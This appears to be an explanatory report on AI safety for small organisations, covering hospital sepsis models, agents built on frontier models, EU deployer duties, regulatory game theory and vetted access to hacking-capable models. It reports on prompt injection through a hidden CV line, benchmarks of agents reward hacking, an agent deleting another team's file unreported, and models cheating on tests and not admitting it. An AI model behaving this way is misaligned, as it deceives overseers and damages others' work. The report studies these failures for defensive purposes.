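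One proposal is a network in which experienced organisations, such as academic medical centres, help smaller ones choose, test and monitor AI tools. The Health AI Partnership, a group of hospitals, universities and companies, began a pilot in 2024 with four community health centres and one community hospital. Each site picked a tool it wanted to use, and staff could attend monthly sessions and get individual advice. An independent evaluation was under way in October 2025, with no results yet.

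The measured results come from an earlier technology, electronic records. From 2010 the federal government paid for regional centres to help small and rural medical practices adopt them. By 2014, 89% of participants had adopted at least part of a record system, compared with 58% of non-participants, though self-selection may explain part of the difference. The figures also measure adoption rather than safety competence, and a hospital can adopt a sepsis model without ever checking it.

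Other remedies rely on rules or advice:

- **Accreditation guidance.** In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It advises hospitals to assign responsibility for AI, monitor how tools perform, check for bias and train staff. The guidance was voluntary, so a hospital could ignore it and keep its accreditation.
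- **Vendor disclosure.** A federal rule issued in 2024 required companies with certified record systems to give users information for evaluating AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. In December 2025 federal officials proposed removing the AI requirements. The surveys described here do not measure whether hospitals used the information.
- **Rural review.** The Federation of American Scientists' *Rural Proofing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that Kansas require its agencies to consider rural conditions before they adopt high-impact AI. This is only a proposal, and it concerns state agencies more than hospitals.

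Disclosure would help most if it covered how a vendor defined success. Epic had published an AUC for its first sepsis model, but a hospital also needed to know that the figure depended on billing codes and on when doctors acted. Even with full disclosure, Michigan could not have learned from the vendor that it should set its threshold at 14. The rules also leave a gap, because models that hospitals build for themselves were outside federal regulation, as Nong and colleagues noted, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).

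Gulamali and colleagues oppose requiring local validation until small hospitals have help with it, because those hospitals would otherwise have to give up AI. How much their patients would lose depends on the model. The two Texas emergency departments would have lost little by switching off Epic's first version. But in a multi-site study, hospitals that used TREWS, a sepsis model that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, had fewer sepsis deaths. If a small hospital had to do without a model that good because it could not afford to test it, patients might die who could have been saved.

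## Businesses that build on AI models

Hospitals usually buy a predictive model built for one task, such as spotting sepsis. A business that builds on a frontier model rents or downloads a more general one, which can write, search, program and operate other software, then decides what to use it for. The business might build a customer-service chatbot, a bookkeeping agent or a tool that only its own staff use.

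Some of a product's safety comes with the model, and the business has to supply the rest. A small firm with no safety staff relies heavily on the model's built-in protections and may not know what they don't cover.

### What the model brings and what the business must add

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as having three parts. The model does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle. Other software, called the scaffold, connects the model to tools and services such as a calendar or a customer database. A business can use the harness to add checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval.

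Suppose a recruitment agency with 20 employees uses an AI agent to read job applications, rank the applicants and book interviews. The provider has trained the model to follow instructions and to refuse some dangerous requests. If the provider also hosts the model, it can filter requests and answers and look for accounts that misuse the service. But the provider can't tell that the agency has given the agent a login that can delete applicants' files, or that it has chosen not to have recruiters read the applications the agent ranks lowest.

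| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour learned in training | Comes with the model | Comes with the model, but further training can weaken it |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider can run them | The business must add its own |
| Monitoring for misuse | The provider can monitor each account | The business must do it |
| Fixes for newly discovered flaws | The provider can apply them for every customer | The business must install a new version |
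| Permissions and access to data | The business decides | The business decides |
| Human review | The business arranges it | The business arranges it |

Permissions matter because an agent can mistake the material it reads for instructions. An applicant might add a line to a CV, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to rank that CV first. This is called prompt injection. Simons and colleagues describe it as an architectural problem, because an agent may fail to distinguish its user's request from text from other sources. Better training can make a model harder to fool, but the agency can't count on the model to catch every case.

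A business that builds an agent on an AI model can limit the damage from someone tricking the agent by restricting what it can access and do. If the agent can only read and rank applications, a successful trick produces a bad shortlist, but if it can also send emails and open every client's records, the same kind of trick could send those records to a stranger. The model provider's monitoring may not help, since the request comes from an honest customer's account and looks like normal work.

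The agency's own controls also have a limited reach. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents involved, several organisations run agents on a shared platform with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. Our recruitment agency could move through all three without noticing if it let its agent book interviews with its own staff, then through a job platform, and finally with whatever agents the applicants use. At each step, the agency would depend more on other people's controls.

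When a business downloads an open-weight model, nobody outside the business will notice if an employee misuses it or an intruder takes it over. Many businesses also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can weaken the safeguards the original developer trained into it, even when the business only wanted the model to learn its products and writing style. The business therefore needs to test the model again after changing it, much as a hospital needs to validate a sepsis model on its own patients, because tests of the original don't establish how safe the altered version is.

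Downloading a model has one safety advantage besides privacy. The business can keep using the exact version it tested, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change or retire that version.

Whichever route a business takes, it gets little evidence about the safety of the model it receives. Barrett and colleagues write that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that frontier developers do not currently supply one.

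### How often models cheat

Models behave very differently even before a business modifies them. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, a fault researchers call reward hacking. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

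*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

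Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst-behaved, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did even worse, so paying for a hosted model doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
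|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary almost as much among Google's models as across the whole table, so a business can't judge a model by which company made it. Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line of models, so a small firm watching its costs might well choose Gemini 3.8 Flash over Gemini 4 Neon and get an agent that cheated almost eight times as often in these tests. The difference may not be due to price, since Gemini 3.8 Flash also belongs to an earlier generation.

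These rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat at a particular firm. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble a recruiter's work. Cheating is also only one of the 17 things the tracker measures. A shop that wants a sales chatbot might care more about the test for "dark patterns", or manipulative ways of steering users, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7%.

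The deleted file also shows how a business's own controls can make up for flaws in the model it receives. If the agent's login had allowed it to delete only its own team's files, the model would have been just as likely to take the shortcut, but the other team would still have its file.

### Instructions, settings and shared records

A business can reduce cheating by telling the agent not to cheat, but only up to a point. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Auditors checked each of the 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, while others read the answer from the computers running the test.

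Dreadnode then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately. In the strictest version, it listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more often. The models also switched from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure.

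Hacking exercises may invite more cheating than office work does, so the rates may not apply to office work. The experiment still gives a small firm reason to write clear instructions, which take little effort, and also to limit what the agent can access. For example, an agent with no internet access can't look up the answer online, regardless of its instructions.

The settings a business chooses can also affect a model's safety. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports tests in which people or programs repeatedly tried to talk models out of their safeguards. One model resisted much better with its reasoning mode switched on and everything else unchanged. Reasoning usually makes a model slower and more expensive to run, so a business might switch it off to save money without realising that it affects safety. Its customers would have no way to tell that reasoning was off.

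Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not reliably admit to trying to cheat when researchers questioned them, and called the behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases. Even when they admitted an action, they often described it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. A business therefore needs logs that it collects separately from the agent's account of its work.

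A business that builds on AI models also needs to consider what its agents can see of one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

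Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned down a teammate's cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others.

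These experiments used tasks with automated checks, and a business whose agents do other work may see a smaller effect. But the differences are large, and they come from what the agents are told about acceptance and whether they share a record, both of which a business controls. A firm that marks bad work as rejected but leaves it where other agents can read it may be spreading the problem, and Vaid's results suggest removing the rejected work altogether.

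Simons and colleagues also point out that people, unlike agents, bring different experience and personalities to their work, and that the resulting friction helps a group notice mistakes and change course. A recruitment agency that replaces five researchers with five copies of one model loses some of that protection, even if each copy is more accurate than the person it replaced.

### What developers and users report

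*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) examines how people who build on existing models deal with these risks. The researchers interviewed 16 developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86 practitioners. They then compared the developers' concerns with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms.

Developers were generally well aware of the risks and worried about data, model behaviour and misuse. Their responses were unsystematic and varied widely between developers. They were often inadequate at the start, when developers prepared a project and selected a model. Carelessness at this stage matters because Gray Swan's rates differ so much between models.

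Developers struggled most with a lack of concrete guidance, but also with poor documentation, a shortage of standard tests and weak methods for monitoring a product after launch. Gao and colleagues want model makers to write better documentation, and they want researchers and policymakers to produce a practical safety checklist. A checklist would suit a small firm better than a long policy, if somebody keeps it up to date.

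The study provides less evidence about small firms in particular. Gao and colleagues suspected that smaller companies and open-source projects would struggle most, because they have fewer resources and regulators may not enforce rules against them. That suspicion was a reason for doing the study, but they don't compare firms by size in their main results. They also recruited most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, a site where people share downloadable models. Businesses that rent a hosted model may have different habits, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about safety may care about it more than most.

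For agents in everyday use, there is a rougher source. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier sorted them, and one incident can have several labels:

| Type of incident | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
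| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Misuse of credentials | 49 | 1.4% |

Nearly four-fifths of the incidents caused either no real damage or a loss the user could recover. The classifier rated 121 as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical.

Nobody has verified these reports, and a failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many tasks agents completed successfully. The posts come largely from sites that programmers use, so they are probably weak evidence about recruiters or accountants. Reward hacking may also be more common than its 6% share suggests, because users notice a deleted folder more easily than a faked test result.

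The collection suggests that many complaints concern actions that permissions could have blocked. Any business can give an agent a login that can't delete records or open other people's accounts. This doesn't require a safety team, but someone has to think about it before the agent starts work.

### What EU law asks of a deployer

The EU AI Act makes some of these local safeguards compulsory for high-risk uses listed in an annex, such as ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A chatbot that answers employees' general questions would normally fall outside the list, even if it ran on the same model as the recruitment agency's agent.

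Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system has its own duties, regardless of how much paperwork the provider supplies. The table applies the main duties to the recruitment agency, following Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

| Duty | What the agency would need |
|---|---|
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | A named recruiter who can overrule the ranking and knows when to step in |
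| Monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions | Regular checks on the rankings, with a record of each |
| Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months in most cases | A retention setting that covers this tool, and someone who can retrieve the logs |
| Suspend use if the system may pose a risk, and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator | A clear threshold for stopping, and a list of whom to contact |
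| Report a serious incident immediately, starting with the provider | A prepared form and a person responsible for sending it |

These duties cover training and controls in more detail than the certificates that US police departments sign to receive surplus rifles. Complying with them also creates records that a regulator can ask to see. They do less to encourage restraint, because they mostly govern how a business uses a high-risk system and let the business decide whether it needs one.

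Some deployers must also assess how the system will affect people's fundamental rights before using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A separate duty on AI literacy among staff has applied since February 2025.

Sharma runs a compliance consultancy and has assessed about a dozen organisations. Many assumed that safety was the vendor's job. When Sharma asked managers to list every AI system in use, they usually named three or four. Then someone from human resources would mention a screening tool on trial, and someone from the legal team would remember software that sorted contracts. Firms often had a general policy on keeping records, but no proof that it covered their AI tools. When Sharma asked who would switch a system off and at what point, often no one answered.

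A dozen clients of one consultant are not a representative sample, and a consultant who sells this kind of help has an interest in finding gaps. But the problems are specific and plausible, and they resemble GAO's finding that federal agencies did not know which facial recognition systems their own staff were using.

Sharma advises firms with few resources to first list their AI systems, then write down why each is or isn't high-risk, then name someone to oversee the riskiest, and finally test whether logging and incident reporting work. The Spanish AI regulator published 16 free, non-binding guides in December 2025 that can help.

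A business that builds its own high-risk tool may have heavier duties than these. The recruitment agency is a deployer if it buys a finished screening product. But if it builds the ranking agent itself on a general-purpose model and uses it under its own name, it can also count as the provider under the Act. It would then have to prepare technical documentation and complete a formal assessment before using the tool.

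Small firms face lower maximum fines. A large company that breaks the deployer duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. An agency with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €60,000. Article 26 makes no exception for size, so the agency must still keep the tool's logs and appoint someone to oversee it.

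The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement to postpone certain high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. According to an editor's note on Sharma's article, the change required formal adoption and publication before it could take effect. A delay gives small firms longer to prepare, but more of them will also choose their tools and set their permissions before anyone can require them to record those decisions.

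### When a rule for one firm lets another do less

Rules for businesses that build on a model can also affect how much safety work the model's maker does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak rule applied only to these businesses can leave the final product less safe than no rule would.

Their model has two firms. A provider develops a general-purpose AI model to a certain level of safety. A business then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer, but not less safe. The firms agree beforehand how to split the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for one or both firms, which it announces before they start.

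The simplest version treats safety as a single number, β. The provider brings it to β₀ and the business raises it to β₁. If the provider's share of the revenue is δ, the two profits are:

- Provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Business: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of improving safety. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so doubling the improvement costs four times as much. It is therefore cheaper for two firms to do half the work each than for one firm to do it all.

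Suppose each point of safety in the finished product brings in $1,000, which the firms split equally. For either firm, 10 points of improvement cost $1,000 and 20 points cost $4,000. The model then gives these results:

| Rule | Provider's work | Business's work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Business's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18,750 | $18,750 |
| Business must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
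| Business must reach 100 | 29 | 71 | 100 | $41,400 | $0 |
| Provider must reach 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | $12,500 | $31,250 |
| Provider must reach 50 and business 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The second row shows how a minimum of 40 can backfire with firms that would otherwise have reached 50. Without a rule, a provider that did no safety work would end up with a product at 25, because the business would add its usual 25 points and stop. Both would lose revenue. Once the law requires 40, the provider knows that the business will make up the difference, so it can do no safety work, save $6,250 and still collect half the revenue from a product at 40.

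In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 that applies only to the business makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. The range is wider when the provider takes a larger share. Small businesses are likely to face a wider range, because they usually pay a large provider's list price and have little power to negotiate.

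A strict rule on the business alone does not backfire in this way. In the third row, the product reaches 100 but the business earns nothing, so a real recruitment agency would probably drop the tool.

With suitable rules for both firms, the product is just as safe and each firm earns more than it did without regulation. An informal promise would not have achieved this, because once the provider had contributed its 50 points, the business would earn more by adding only 25, whereas the rules commit each firm to its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

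They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms choose performance as well as safety, and found both effects again. So the result isn't confined to one simple version of the equations. But the simulations are not evidence about how real companies behave, which depends on whether the assumptions hold.

One assumption of the model is that customers pay more for a safer product. If they can't tell which product is safer, neither firm has a commercial reason to invest in safety, so a weak rule has no voluntary effort to displace. In the model, even a low minimum standard then helps and can't backfire. This case may describe the recruitment agency better, because its clients see the shortlist but not the applicants the agent wrongly rejected.

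In the model, either firm's safety work can also substitute for the other's. That is reasonable for filters, which either firm can run, but much less so for permissions and human review. The provider can't decide which files the agency's agent may open, however much it spends on training. If the provider cuts that spending, a recruiter who checks every ranking may catch more of the cheating, but won't make the AI model less likely to cheat.

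Perfect compliance is another strong assumption. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the provider can do less about safety because it knows that the business will meet the standard. A provider would be unwise to count on that if real deployers are like Sharma's clients. Large providers also serve customers in many industries and countries, most of which a single rule won't cover, and they could lose customers everywhere if their AI model is dangerous. The results were mixed when Laufer and colleagues gave an example with three businesses instead of one, as the rule made the product less safe in two of the three fields.

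The model is best read as a warning about a possible side effect. Laufer draws a modest lesson from it in Fast Company Middle East, arguing that regulators should ask what each company in the chain needs to contribute rather than which single company is best placed to prevent harm.

According to the equations, requiring the provider in the example to reach 25, the level it had chosen for itself, would be enough to stop the weak rule on the business from reducing safety. For AI models, that could mean holding providers to the testing, filtering and monitoring they already do before asking their smaller customers to do more.

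## Vetted access to AI models with strong hacking ability

A list of a program's weaknesses helps engineers fix them, but it also helps criminals break in. AI providers therefore block much hacking work on the models that any business can rent. Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also supplied vetted applicants with models that have fewer of these blocks.

Anthropic introduced its strictest controls for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also wrote many exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) without human guidance.

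### How the ordinary blocks work

Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that these classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find flaws in a program, because an attacker could send the same words. As a safety margin, they block some requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic set its largest margin yet for Claude Fable 5, which is available to the general public and shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5.

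Honest users therefore trigger false alarms. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German security blogger van de Meer (2026) describes how the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 stopped an answer mid-session and switched to a weaker model. Van de Meer applied to Anthropic's verification programme, passed an identity check and got access with fewer blocks.

The security researcher Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares vetted access programmes to the checks US banks must make before they open an account. A bank can't tell from a transfer alone whether the money is criminal, so it also finds out who the customer is. Similarly, a classifier can't tell from a request to find flaws alone whether the purpose is criminal, and vetting gives the provider information about the sender.

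### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a group it called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Nolan (2026) reported at the time, in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

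On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations whose code could be catastrophic if successfully attacked. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also joined, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

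Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list, before it got access to Mythos. A stolen login would have given an attacker the capability that Anthropic was withholding.

This selection favoured organisations whose software many others use. A water utility that serves 9,000 people would not qualify on its own, but the company that makes its control software might. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such capabilities. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that Anthropic could never enrol them all by hand.

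### Three tiers and an application form

Anthropic also ran a separate Cyber Verification Program, which at first reduced the blocks only on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 it expanded this programme to Mythos and moved Glasswing's members into it. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported the change as a wider opening for vetted professionals. It also meant that organisations could now apply for a tier under published rules, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

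| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, longer at busy times |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

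A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier, where Anthropic and the US government review every new applicant together. All three tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Suppose the twelve-employee water utility applies. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to choose Defense Access, and running a utility does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. A manager gives the utility's legal name, address and registration number, proves their identity and describes the security work. The manager also declares that staff need a second proof of identity to log in, and that the utility replaces its API keys (long passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven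 days.

The utility could have Mythos within two days without having to prove that any of its twelve employees can tell a real flaw from a false alarm, or knows what to do if the agent starts testing the live pump controls.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began more openly, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations. In April it set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code.

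Trusted Access later became part of a larger programme called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the addition of two access tiers. OpenAI now calls them Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red:

- **Blue** reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work such as checking code and analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply. The newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards.
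- **Red** covers break-in tests and exploits, and is for organisations only, with a few exceptions. It includes the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber, while the stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

The two companies therefore treat small defenders differently. Anthropic lets an individual with Defense Access use its strongest model for defensive tasks, while OpenAI reserves its specialised models, and reduced refusals on its newest general models, for Red.

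In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks applicants for identification and details of their professional use. It acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and also relies on other safeguards. Paying for the service does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how an organisation gets access. A contractor verifies the business, then OpenAI does its own eligibility and suitability checks. An approved organisation can't use Daybreak until an administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects. OpenAI recommends starting with a narrow task on a single code repository or alert, and tells the organisation to name the person who will run it and the person who will review it.

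### What the conditions test

Most of the conditions for access cover who the applicants are, what they want to do and how well they protect their accounts. Few test whether applicants know how to use the model safely.

| What the applicant must show, do or accept | Where it applies | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of who the person or business is | Both companies, all tiers | Identity |
| A description of the security work | Both companies, all tiers | Purpose |
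| Confirmation that someone in charge of the systems authorises each test | Anthropic's Red Team Access, for in-house and government teams | Purpose |
| A login that a fake website cannot capture | Anthropic's upper two tiers, and Defense Access from 15 December 2026; OpenAI's individual users, through a hardware key | Security |
| Company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks on staff | Anthropic's upper two tiers | Security |
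| One centrally managed login system and, by default, a list of permitted network addresses | Daybreak Red; the address list is for direct access to GPT-6 Cyber | Security |
| Certificates, published work or evidence of past tests | Anthropic's Red Team Access, in different combinations | Skill in security testing |
| Information about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities | OpenAI may ask for it | Skill, loosely |
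| Storage of requests and answers so that the provider can look for misuse | Anthropic, with some exemptions | Conduct after approval |

Anthropic applies its strictest test of skill to small security firms. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent test report, contract document or client reference.

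These are sensible ways to find out whether people can test security professionally. Someone who has carried out authorised tests has probably learned to agree on limits with the client and stay inside them. But this is evidence about human testing, and an AI agent can fail in ways that a human tester would not. Neither company's published conditions include an exam on how its models overreach, invent results or mistake the material they read for instructions. OpenAI's guide suggests an initial check in which the model writes an exploit for a known flaw on the user's own machine, which confirms that access works but doesn't show that the user can supervise the model.

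The security conditions are stronger than the promises police departments make to receive surplus rifles, because software enforces some of them. If a company on Anthropic's own platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it complies. Until 15 December, a Defense Access workspace there also accepts only API keys that expire within seven days. DLA would need an inspector to discover an equivalent breach by a police department. Organisations only declare that they meet other conditions, such as background checks.

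Anthropic also prefers evidence it can check, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This rule would have made it harder for GAO's invented police agency to get approved, though only a similar undercover test would show whether Anthropic's reviewers follow it.

Some conditions encourage restraint. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain which tasks they can't do in the tier below. Anthropic advises approved organisations to give each team only the tier it needs, and to give no special access to staff who don't do security work. OpenAI's controls are off by default. However, an administrator on a busy team might turn everything on for everyone the rules allow.

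### A scan instead of the model

In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a way for users to benefit from Mythos without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it towards harm, and much lower when the user can receive only a specific output, such as a fix for a flaw.

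The service, Claude Security, works in four steps:

1. A customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan selects a repository of its own code.
2. Mythos 5 scans the code for flaws.
3. The customer receives a report that gives each flaw a category, a severity, a level of confidence and a suggested fix.
4. A person must review and approve every patch, or repair, before the customer can apply it.

The customer never writes instructions to Mythos. If staff want help with the repair, they use the ordinary models the organisation already has. A dishonest employee could therefore misuse the report but could not ask Mythos to turn a flaw into a working attack.

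This design replaces some of the vetting. The interface limits what customers can do with the model, so Anthropic relies less on what applicants say they will use it for. Customers also have no login with direct access to Mythos that someone could steal. But the report would be valuable to a thief until the customer fixed the flaws. The arrangement is safest when customers scan only code they own.

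Human approval also requires skill. The approval step keeps a person responsible for a patch but does not make them competent to judge it. Suppose the scan finds that a hospital's booking system accepts dangerous input, and the suggested patch rejects every name that contains punctuation. An experienced programmer would notice that patients called O'Brien could no longer book, but a manager with no programming background might approve the patch because the report labels the flaw as severe.

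Many small organisations also have no code of their own to scan. Anthropic expects to reach them through the security products they already buy, with Mythos working in the background. Its verification programme now takes applications from firms that want to offer such services. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and give the customer only finished, reviewed work. In a "constrained" product, customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers write their own instructions. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak users from passing access on to customers and has a separate partner programme for this.

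### More flaws than people can fix

By early June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post, gives October figures of 129,000 verified findings by partners and 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans. It also warns that verified flaws have not necessarily been fixed.

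After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, tell the software's maintainers, and write and test a patch. Users are protected only once they install it. Suppose three volunteers maintain a program that thousands of companies use, and can handle six reports a week. If a partner's scan produces 240 reports, the volunteers will need 40 weeks. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Attackers might then be able to find the remaining flaws themselves before the volunteers finish.

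Anthropic said in June that checking, disclosing and patching bugs had become the bottleneck. In October, when it launched further support for defenders, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that outside experts agreed that fixing bugs was the main constraint.

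Repairs are therefore a better measure of success than discoveries. Help Net Security reported that by April 2026, OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. That number can't be compared directly with Glasswing's 10,000, because the two programmes covered different software over different periods.

Many partners also use Mythos to write patches and to check software before release, which prevents some flaws from reaching users. But a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust each patch, and a small organisation has to install it. An approved partner could find and repair a flaw in a week while a rural clinic kept running the old version for a year.

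### Break-ins, misuse and an agent that overstepped

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reports that they belonged to a private Discord group that looked for unreleased AI models, and that one of them had a link to a company that worked for Anthropic. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that they guessed the model's online location from the names of earlier models and from details leaked in another company's data breach. A security expert quoted by IANS blamed a contractor, predictable addresses and shared credentials.

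The group said it had used Mythos regularly, but reportedly not for hacking. Security Magazine reported that Anthropic was investigating whether the group had gained access through a vendor's systems. If so, stricter checks on Glasswing's members would not have prevented it, and Anthropic's own contractors may not have met the security standards it was asking recipients to meet.

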